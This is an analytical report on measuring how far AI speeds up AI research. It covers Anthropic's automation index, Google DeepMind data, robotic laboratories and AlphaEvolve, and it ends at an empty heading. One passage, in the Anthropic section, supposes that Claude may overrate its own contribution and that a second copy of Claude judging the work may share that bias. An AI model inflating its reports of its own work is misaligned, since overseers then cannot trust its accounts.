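Anthropic's more recent figure measures how much of the work Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate their compute. Anthropic created the R&D Automation Index for the first of these.

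The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. The levels that matter most at present are AL3 and AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

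IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculates the index:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
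4. A separate copy of Claude then assigned an automation level.

By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise looks sudden partly because the index counts only work that has crossed a threshold. Suppose Claude's share of a typical task grows from 60% to 70%, and the judge places the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" at 65%. Many tasks would change level at about the same time, even though Claude would be doing only slightly more of each. Progress from AL2 to AL3 does not change the 26% figure.

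Research also may not get much faster when Claude leads a quarter of the work. If these tasks used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time and the company would move about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also speeds up tasks it collaborates on, or smaller because people still have to supervise it or because the remaining tasks wait for experiments to finish.

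According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If Claude overrates its own contribution, having another copy of Claude judge it may not remove the bias. Human raters could check a random sample of the 378 detailed categories at fairly low cost.

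Anthropic also sampled how it divided its research compute in one week of July. About 6% went to safety work, but the share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

### Google DeepMind finds no clear acceleration

Google DeepMind published similar data in October 2026 in a 217-page safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model (thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*). According to iXBT's summary, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, nearly as much as at Anthropic. However, staff fully delegated only 11.9% of proposed code changes to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April, and about 88% still needed a person's edits.

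The company interviewed 12 senior staff and found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Its index of its models' capability, based on 92 tests, has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributes to more investment and compute, not to help from AI.

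Google DeepMind's results are a reason not to read too much into the share of code that AI writes. Its agents could still be having an effect, since a real increase of 30% might be too small to detect in a few months of data. Twelve senior staff may also see the work differently from the people who use agents all day. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the same week that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. That is consistent with the report if this help has not yet changed the overall pace much.

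### Activity, completed tasks and progress

Most of the published figures measure activity or completed tasks, and only a few measure the capability of the resulting models, which is a closer measure of research progress.

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time, OpenAI | Activity | From 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Code merged per engineer, Anthropic | Activity | 8-fold since 2024 |
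| Tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI | Tasks that agents complete alone | From 23% to 46% in seven months |
| Automation index, Anthropic | Share of work that Claude leads | From under 1% to 26% in six months |
| Poll of 130 staff, Anthropic | Staff's estimate of their own output | 4-fold compared with no AI |
| Capability index, OpenAI | Capability of the resulting models | 16.4 points a year, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 |
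| Capability index, Google DeepMind | Capability of the resulting models | 30% faster, not statistically significant |

Model capability increased much less than activity. Some difference is to be expected, because faster coding moves the bottleneck to review, judgement or compute. The rows also use different units and periods, so dividing one by another would not give a meaningful conversion rate.

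Measures of capability are hard to interpret because they combine the effect of agents with that of extra compute and staff. OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. A company could therefore speed up its research considerably without any change in perplexity.

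Self-selection affects nearly all the data on individual staff. Researchers give agents the tasks they expect to go well, and those who benefit most probably use agents most. Comparing the heaviest users at OpenAI with the median would therefore overstate how much agents help the average researcher. The heaviest users might also be people who were already running the most experiments, or members of the teams with the most chips.

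A comparison group would help separate these effects. Anthropic could create one during its 14-day wait by letting some randomly chosen teams use the new model immediately. Two weeks is too short to see which ideas succeed in a larger model, but long enough to compare how quickly teams complete experiments of similar size.

Commercial interests may bias the figures in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents whose success they report, and evidence of rapid progress may attract customers and investors. But evidence that AI is speeding up its own development invites regulation, and US Representative Ro Khanna has announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. Google DeepMind found no clear acceleration, which supports its assessment that this risk is low for now.

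Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data. METR assessed research acceleration at the company in October 2026, though Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Outside evaluators can check how a company counts its tasks and whether it has left out unfavourable results. To estimate the effect of agents, they would also need records of how much compute each team had and when it gained access to each model.

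## Experiments in robotic laboratories

The research cycles that OpenAI and Anthropic measure run mostly on computers. In chemistry and biology, researchers have to test their ideas on real materials, and AI has so far sped up the thinking more than the testing. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes a survey by Google and the research group MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About three quarters said AI saved them time, with an average saving of almost seven hours a week. But 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and the bottleneck they named most often was physical experiments and data collection. Autonomous laboratories are meant to speed up this work.

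### One turn of the loop

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, makes, copies and reads DNA. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe how six agents run it:

1. A planning agent designs a procedure from a request in plain language. A second agent searches the literature for it, and a third checks which reagents are in stock.
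2. A programming agent turns the procedure into code for the instruments.
3. An execution agent schedules the code, and robotic arms and pipettes carry it out.
4. Instruments measure the result, which the execution agent checks and reports to the planner.
5. If the result isn't good enough, a sixth agent suggests why, and the planner designs a new procedure.

The second step works only if the agent has a description of what each instrument can do. AutoDNA's programming agent reads the technical manuals and reduces each instrument to a few commands. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. When Wu and colleagues withheld these commands, the agent wrote a vague outline that no machine could execute. When it had them, it wrote working code for a genetic test, detected that it had left out a reagent transfer, and had the robot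 close the tubes before heating them.

Laboratories differ most in how they choose the next experiment. Many use a statistical optimizer, which picks new settings to improve a single score. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents write down a hypothesis and test conditions where it predicted failure as well as success. In 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, the agents found that good crystals grow best between 650 and 690 °C. An experimenter who tried temperatures 100 degrees apart could have missed that range.

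### Where robots save time

A laboratory that operates day and night runs 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person who works 40. Robots can also handle many samples at once. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a University of Toronto experiment in which 96 small wells of chemicals reacted for eight hours at 60 °C. That averages five minutes per sample, but the researchers still had to wait eight hours for the complete results.

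Chemical and biological processes limit how quickly many experiments can finish. Yeast cells divide about once every 90 minutes at best, and a furnace may need hours to turn powders into a new compound. As with the steps of a training run, extra equipment can increase the number of experiments without making any one finish sooner.

Faster measurement can save only the time that measurement used to take. Squires (2026) reports in *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery* that researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado cut the time for one kind of optical measurement from 60–90 minutes to less than a second. If a sample takes four hours to make and 75 minutes to measure, an instant measurement makes the whole cycle only 1.3 times as fast.

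Choosing experiments better can save more time, because it makes some of them unnecessary. It helps most where each experiment is slow.

### Three semiconductors at the first attempt

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026), a Google paper from August 2026, describes connecting Co-Scientist to a partly automated furnace for chemical vapour deposition. Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. In chemical vapour deposition, hot vapours react on a surface and leave a thin film. The recipe sets conditions such as temperature, gas flow and timing, and the right values vary between furnaces.

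Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes. The furnace then grew single layers of three semiconductors on the first attempt: molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. Each layer is three atoms thick, and engineers hope to use these materials in transistors smaller than silicon allows.

According to TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder, developing such recipes had previously taken days. A person still had to load the samples. In its fast mode, the furnace grew smaller and less uniform crystals than optimised recipes do, which matters because a chip needs billions of nearly identical transistors. Schmidgall doesn't know whether the recipes would work in another laboratory.

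All three materials were already well known, so Gemini could draw on published recipes. The result is good evidence that a model can adapt known chemistry to a particular machine, but little evidence about whether it can find new materials. A less familiar task took much more help. Co-Scientist needed 25 rounds of human feedback to design a safer way to make MXenes, layered materials that chemists usually produce by etching with hazardous chemicals. The product had the right kind of layers, but the team has yet to confirm its atomic structure.

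### Cheaper protein from thousands of mixtures

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger experiment with a full closed loop. They studied cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up cells, called lysate, and dozens of other ingredients. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory prepared and measured them on plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each to average out random variation. Before every run, software checked that the robots could physically carry out the design.

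The goal was to reduce the cost of a gram of protein:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports a lowest cost of $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. The yield rose 27%, from 2.4 to 3.04 grams per litre. These figures imply that the cost of a litre of the mixture also fell by about 23%, from $1,676 to roughly $1,280. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford University set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

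The 40% can't all be credited to GPT-5, because people kept improving the experiment between rounds.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 relied on what it already knew |
| 2 | 32 | Results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Extra reagents, which GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, data-analysis tools, the paper with the earlier record, better DNA and lysate |
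| 5 | 62 | Mainly the new results |
| 6 | 128 | A different way of scoring designs |

Cost and yield improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got better information and the staff supplied better ingredients. Separating their effects would require changing one at a time. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises the model's access to tools and papers, after which GPT-5 took three rounds and two months to set the record.

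Staff also prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, identical mixtures often gave very different yields. People diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and replaced others that tended to form solids. The typical variation in yield between identical mixtures then fell from above 40% to 17%.

The project took six months, or about a month per round. The protein reaction takes only 20 hours, less than 3% of an average round, so a faster reaction would hardly have shortened the project. Much of the remaining time went to running up to 146 plates, preparing supplies and improving the procedure. Running reactions in parallel, however, saved a great deal of time. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI gives more than 36,000 on 580. Testing even the smaller number one at a time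 would have taken 67 years.

The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in a 2-millilitre tube but only 0.29 at the small scale of the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. Staff had to test promising mixtures by hand in the larger tubes. Using only the plate results, they might have chosen a different mixture as the best. OpenAI also notes that the result covers one protein and one type of lysate.

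### DNA synthesis and yeast

AutoDNA's agents improved a procedure that builds DNA one letter at a time with an enzyme. Over four rounds they changed the washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The share of strands that gained the correct next letter at each step rose from 93% to 98%. Losses multiply with each step, so after 100 steps a 93% yield leaves 0.07% of strands correct, while a 98% yield leaves about 13%. In the fifth round the agents tried a shorter reaction time, saw the yield drop slightly, and stopped.

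The final yield matched the best that human experts had published, but did not clearly exceed it. AutoDNA saved time mainly by sharing equipment. The agents merged two similar procedures they had to test and ran both in 399 minutes, compared with 1,435 minutes one after the other. That is 3.6 times as fast, though a human team might also have run them side by side.

Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) summarises the version that appeared in Nature in November, which gives a speedup of 3.2 for concurrent procedures. AutoDNA also stored digital data in DNA and read it back without error, a task that Wu and colleagues say takes more than 9,300 machine steps on over 20 instruments. People only restocked the reagents and serviced the equipment. AutoDNA probably came closest of the laboratories in this section to running by itself, and its greatest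 achievement may be the length of the procedure rather than any new discovery.

A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden did find something apparently new, although people did more of the work. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the laboratory's software searched about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology for logical patterns and combined them with measurements of the cells' chemistry. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, and the researchers chose some involving five amino acids for testing.

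One prediction was that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid. The experiment didn't support the expected mechanism, so the researchers fed the results back into the software, which selected another compound, aminoadipate. In the next experiment, the yeast's growth under formic acid improved by about 7% for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The researchers believe nobody had shown this effect before.

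The Chalmers system also keeps failed experiments in a database, which made at least one new run unnecessary. When the software proposed that the compound proline might protect against formic acid, the database already held measurements that contradicted this. But people had to carry plates between workstations and refill supplies, so the laboratory couldn't repeat its cycle unattended.

### Spoiled batches and a disputed discovery

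Running many experiments at once is risky because one mistake can affect most of them. In autumn 2026, Google and the company Molecule.one used Gemini 4 Argon and a chemistry model called Maria to look for a new chemical reaction. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the models developed a plan within three days, and chemists adjusted it. A robotic laboratory then ran 384 experiments, nearly all of which contained two incompatible ingredients. Neither the chemists nor the models had noticed the problem beforehand.

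One experiment without the problematic ingredient worked. The team replaced that ingredient, and the next batch succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts. A final test with all the steps in a single container succeeded in six of seven. The project took only a month, so the mistake didn't ruin it. But a few trial experiments before the large batch could have revealed the mistake using far fewer resources. AI researchers similarly try a change on small models before a large training run.

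Wrong conclusions can be more harmful than failed experiments. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes powders, bakes them and examines the product with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported in Nature that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the journal later published a correction.

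The dispute concerned the measurement step of the loop. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, but similar arrangements can give similar patterns. Software that accepts a wrong match may record a known material as a new one. In a closed loop, it may then choose the next experiment based on that error.

Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now goes through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but it doesn't necessarily discover useful materials 100 times as fast. People decide what to investigate. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can sometimes fix the fault from home using the laboratory's cameras.

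### Funding and results

Investors and governments are spending far more on autonomous laboratories than the published discoveries alone would explain. McKay reports in *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* that Periodic Labs raised $300 million at its launch in 2025. Nvidia's investment arm was among the backers. Lila Sciences is using data from its own laboratories to train AI for scientific reasoning. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, argues that most Nobel-level discoveries depend on intelligence rather than the number of experiments.

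In the United States, the Genesis Mission aims to connect AI models, automated facilities and data from the national laboratories. The government has backed it with hundreds of millions of dollars in awards. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which hosts one of the first large installations, sets out its plans in *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026). DeepTech reports that the National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million in July for a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The laboratory plans to make and study more than 300,000 proteins in four years.

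China expanded its programme after the Genesis Mission began. Its five-year plan, published in March 2026, calls for faster development of AI-driven science. In April the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne, a platform of models and scientific data for hundreds of universities and laboratories. Mint reports that Chinese companies with automated laboratories prefer research that can soon make a profit, while American start-ups raised about $1 billion last year, mostly for more speculative work. XtalPi, a drug-discovery company in Shenzhen, generated millions of possible molecules on computers and narrowed them to hundreds before robots tested any. One of the molecules may become a treatment for a type of stomach cancer.

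| Organisation | Money or aim | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | $300 million for work on superconductors, chip cooling and other materials | Agents help engineers at one chipmaker interpret data on heat |
| Lila Sciences | AI that reasons about science | An experimental cancer therapy at about 1% of the leading effort's cost, by the company's own account |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | $47 million Ginkgo system; autonomy in every experiment within five years | Robots carry samples to a microscope |
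| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Catalysts developed ten times as fast, with thousands of samples a day | Much faster measurements, but people still set the experimental conditions |
| XtalPi and JinkoSolar | A facility to test 1,000 solar cells a day | Still being built |

The figure in the last row would be a very large increase, since a human researcher makes one or two new solar-cell prototypes a day. But a factory-like laboratory may find a slightly better solar cell without affecting AI. Its results would speed up AI progress only if they improved the hardware or the models.

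### From a new material to a chip factory

Better materials could make transistors smaller or carry heat away from chips more effectively. A new circuit design can often use a factory's existing processes, but a new material may need new equipment and many extra tests.

The semiconductors that Google grew show how long this can take. Silicon transistors perform worse as they shrink, while two-dimensional materials keep their properties even at a few atoms thick. In 2025, Penn State researchers built the first computer made entirely from such materials, using molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide. The computer was very simple, and it came about 14 years after researchers made working transistors from single layers of molybdenum disulfide.

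Heat was one obstacle. Growing molybdenum disulfide usually requires temperatures above 550 °C to break down the starting chemicals, but silicon circuits start to degrade above 400 °C, according to MIT News. Engineers had to build a new furnace with two chambers to grow the material directly on a finished chip. A recipe that produces excellent crystals may therefore be useless to a chipmaker if it damages the circuits underneath.

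Graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, has taken even longer. Researchers isolated it in 2004. *Adisyn confirms graphene deposition across a full 200mm wafer* (Peleg, 2026) reports that the company covered a full 200-millimetre wafer with graphene in August 2026, but factories use 300-millimetre wafers for advanced AI chips. Adisyn must also show that it can repeat the process with few defects, build the graphene into working devices and get customers to approve it. The two-year factory upgrade would come after that.

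These examples suggest that a new transistor material can take well over a decade to reach a chip factory, though they don't establish a typical time. If it takes 12 years, and researchers spend one of those years finding a good recipe, a laboratory that found the recipe ten times as fast would help the material reach the factory less than 11 months sooner.

Autonomous laboratories could save more time if they also helped with the later steps. Squires quotes Joey Luther, who leads semiconductor work at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, as saying that it is hard to reproduce another laboratory's films. Robots repeat a procedure exactly, which should help a company find out why some batches have more defects than others. Cooling materials may reach chips sooner than transistor materials, because a manufacturer can often add them after finishing the transistors. Periodic Labs is working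 with a chipmaker on heat problems, but has not announced a cooling material in commercial use.

### Experimental results as training data

Data from experiments could affect AI sooner, since a developer can use it without waiting for a factory. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and a model trained only on successes may not learn where a method stops working. Periodic Labs plans to train models on its failed experiments as well. The Chinese company MGI Tech and Shanghai AI Laboratory plan to train models on results and corrections from robotic biology. Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory near San Francisco, according to a Reuters report cited by DeepTech.

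Such data might teach models some of the practical skill that papers rarely describe. A Google DeepMind essay gives the example of knowing how to get a particular cell line to grow. But robots record only what their sensors measure. A skilled biologist may notice that a liquid looks cloudy, but an automated laboratory without a camera would not record this.

This is little data by the standards of language models. If a written record of each protein mixture and its yield took 500 tokens, all 29,527 mixtures would come to about 15 million tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about a million times as many. Some laboratories produce far more raw data, especially images. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week and has more than 50 petabytes of data, which it uses to map cells and search for drug targets. Such data may be very valuable for a specialised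 biological model but do little to help a model write code or plan AI research.

Developers could also use experiments to score a model's proposals during reinforcement learning, but the wait for results would be a serious problem. In the 20 hours that a single protein reaction takes, a model can get 1,200 successive results from a one-minute coding test. Running plates in parallel would produce more results per day, but the model would still have to wait for the reactions to finish to learn from its latest attempt.

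There is good evidence that experimental data can improve specialised AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a large, carefully checked collection of structures that scientists had measured over decades. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, sees AlphaFold as the example to follow and worries that researchers will train models on poor existing data because collecting better data costs more. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, believes that models must master the sciences before they can reach general intelligence.

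None of the laboratories described here has shown that its data made a general AI model more capable, or that a material it discovered is in use in AI chips. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 used the results of each round to design the next, which improved the mixtures but is different from training a better model. A company could test the value of such data by training two copies of a model, one with the experimental records and one with the same amount of other data. If the first copy designed better experiments for a laboratory whose data was not used to train either copy, it would have learned something useful about science from the records. To show that the original laboratory had sped up AI progress, the first copy would also have to do better at AI research tasks.

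## Cases of AI improving chips, code and data centres

AI that works on code and chip designs has already improved AI hardware, but robotic laboratories have not yet done so. Google has published the most detailed cases, in which AI made individual pieces of code up to 32% faster, while the measured effects on Google's total compute and on training time were around 1%.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

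*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent of the same name, which improves a program by trying many changes and building on the best ones. An engineer marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluator that runs and scores each version. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from a database, shows it to a Gemini model along with other good versions and their scores, and asks for a change. It then scores the new version and adds it to the database if it looks promising. In 2025 a small, fast model made most of the proposals, and a stronger one occasionally made better ones.

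AlphaEvolve first runs candidate programs on small, easy tests, so bad ideas use little compute. Its selection step also preserves variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to code for calculating with encrypted data, explains that it can select programs by length and complexity as well as score. A short program with an unusual idea can survive even if longer ones score higher. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on its earlier successes, the results got clearly worse.

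A search needs thousands of proposals, and testing one can take up to 100 hours of computing. At 100 hours each, 2,000 proposals would take 200,000 compute-hours, so the method suits problems where tests need little computing or the answer is very valuable. It also needs a way to score proposals automatically, which rules out most physical experiments.

### Fitting more jobs into Google's data centres

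Google's Borg software assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors still have room, the spare processor capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule to rank the machines that could take a new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule it found gives each machine the score

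−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to least when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines where the job would use processors and memory in equal proportion. A machine where the job needs 20% of each scores −2.4. One where it needs 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75, and would be more likely to end up with idle processors and no memory.

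AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator, using past workloads. Google checked the best one on more recent data and then deployed it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's compute. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025. The evidence is strong because Google confirmed the simulated gain in production and compared the new rule with the one it already used. However, the 0.7% covers all of Google's computing, so the gain for AI research could be larger or smaller. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as world sales of AI chips do, 0.7% is less than three days of growth.

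### A faster kernel and 1% of Gemini's training time

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. To multiply large matrices, a kernel splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. Engineers either ran a new search for every shape or wrote a general rule by hand, which could take months.

AlphaEvolve developed a new rule for an important kernel in Gemini's training. It timed candidate rules on real TPUs using half of the matrix shapes that Google had collected from the kernel's users, and the other half served as a test. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google uses the new rule in production. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days instead of several months, but Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement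 that engineers would have needed weeks, so the saving in engineers' time is much less certain than the kernel's speedup.

The overall gain is small, as Amdahl's law predicts, because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If an operation takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/s).

Suppose a kernel takes 4% of training time and runs 25% faster. It then takes 4%/1.25, or 3.2%, of the original training time, which saves 0.8%. By the same formula, Google's figures imply that its kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time.

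| Share of training time | Saving if 25% faster | Saving if twice as fast | Saving if instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

A 1% saving can still be worth the effort. On a final training run that costs $390 million, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, it would save about $4 million. But halving the training time would take 69 such savings in a row. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, algorithmic progress produces a 1% saving in about two days.

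Saving engineers' time could matter more when a new chip arrives. Nvidia's GB300, for instance, achieved only about half its predicted output in the test with Kimi K3. If better tuning closed such a gap months sooner, the company would gain far more than 1% during those months.

AlphaEvolve also worked on FlashAttention, a kernel that calculates how strongly tokens attend to one another. It sped up a version used to run models on GPUs by 32% and the surrounding code by 15%, although a compiler had already optimised both. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much this reduced the total cost of running the model, or whether Google deployed the faster code.

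### Circuits, caches and outside customers

AlphaEvolve has also edited a chip design. It removed some unnecessary bits from the Verilog code that describes an arithmetic circuit in the TPU. Designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. But synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into logic gates, found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

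Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean says one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. This may be the circuit from 2025. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of data). Earlier work had taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut the data written to storage per request by 20%.

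Companies outside Google have begun to use AlphaEvolve too. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. This is far more than the 1% gain for Gemini, perhaps because Klarna's code, like the code in Anthropic's speed test, had more room for improvement. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) that Google later updated.

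| Case | Compared with | Local gain | In production | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Rule already in use | Better packing of jobs | Yes | 0.7% of Google's compute |
| Matrix kernel | Experts' rule | 23% faster | Yes | 1% less training time |
| FlashAttention | Compiler-optimised code | 32% faster | Not reported | Not reported |
| TPU circuit, 2025 | Highly optimised design | Fewer bits | Accepted for a TPU | Probably none, since other tools found it |
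| Cache rules, 2026 | Months of human work | Two days of work | Not reported | Not reported |
| Klarna's model, 2026 | Klarna's existing training | Twice as fast | Not reported | One model's training time halved |

Google DeepMind's 2026 update doesn't give any of Google's new gains as a share of total cost, so the 2025 scheduling and kernel results are still the best evidence of AlphaEvolve's overall effect on Google's AI work.

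### The AlphaChip dispute

Google's claims about AI and chip layout are older and more controversial. Chip designers have to decide where to place macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. A poor arrangement lengthens the wires, which can make the chip slower and less efficient. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) claimed that Google's AI produced layouts as good as human experts' or better. Google researchers published the method in Nature in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip. According to The Register (2023), the Nature paper reported that the AI took less than six hours to do work that takes engineers months.

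AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning. It places the macros one at a time, and other software then arranges the smaller components around them. The result gets a cost,

W + 0.5D + 0.5C,

where W measures the length of the wires, D how densely the components are packed, and C how congested the wiring is. AlphaChip tries to make this cost as low as possible. It can practise on other designs before it starts on a new one, which Google calls pre-training.

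Researchers led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego challenged the claims in 2023. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined their results with an unpublished internal Google study and concluded that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer of the bad ones as it runs.

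Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego team had not run the published method. They said the team had skipped pre-training, collected practice data with a twentieth as many processes, stopped training too early and tested on old manufacturing technologies. On one public design, Google's model without pre-training needed 48 hours to nearly match what the pre-trained one produced in six. They also pointed out that Markov was a co-author of the unpublished study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

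Nature investigated and upheld the paper in 2024, adding a clarification. However, Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism* reports that an outside expert retracted a Nature commentary praising the work. Markov maintained that Google had addressed none of the major concerns.

The San Diego team then repeated its tests to answer Google's objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained model, trained it for longer and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. The table shows the results for a 7-nanometre design that Google had published.

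| Method | Cost (lower is better) | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 55 hours | 8 GPUs and 576 processor threads |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 11 hours | 80 processor threads |
| Commercial software | 0.946 | About 1 minute | 16 processor threads |
| Human expert | 1.126 | Not reported | |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that Google's recommended hardware would be about 2.6 times as fast, cutting AlphaChip's time to about 21 hours. AlphaChip clearly beat the human expert and the commercial software on this cost measure, but the measure is a poor guide to the quality of a finished chip. Its correlation was only 0.32 with power use and 0.09 with signals arriving late, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a larger 7-nanometre design, AlphaChip achieved a lower cost than simulated annealing, but the commercial software's layout used about 4% less power than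 AlphaChip's and took one hour to produce, against 113 hours for AlphaChip's.

Pre-training also helped less than Google had reported. On three versions of one design, a model trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as the pre-trained ones. But on a much larger design, only the pre-trained models produced a usable result.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the Nature results by anyone else. One outside expert told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself if AlphaChip works as well as Google claims. Google's main evidence is its own use of the method, with 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. The chip company MediaTek has also adopted an extended version. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat two commercial programs in a blind internal comparison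 in 2020, by 13 designs to 4 against one and 15 to 1 against the other. Standard licences for such software forbid publishing the details.

Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts in expensive chips is good evidence that they work, but it doesn't show that other software would have done worse. Estimates of how much AI has sped up chip design therefore depend on what AlphaChip is compared with. It saves a great deal of time compared with months of human work, but it may save none compared with programs that finish in minutes or hours.

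### From a design to a working chip

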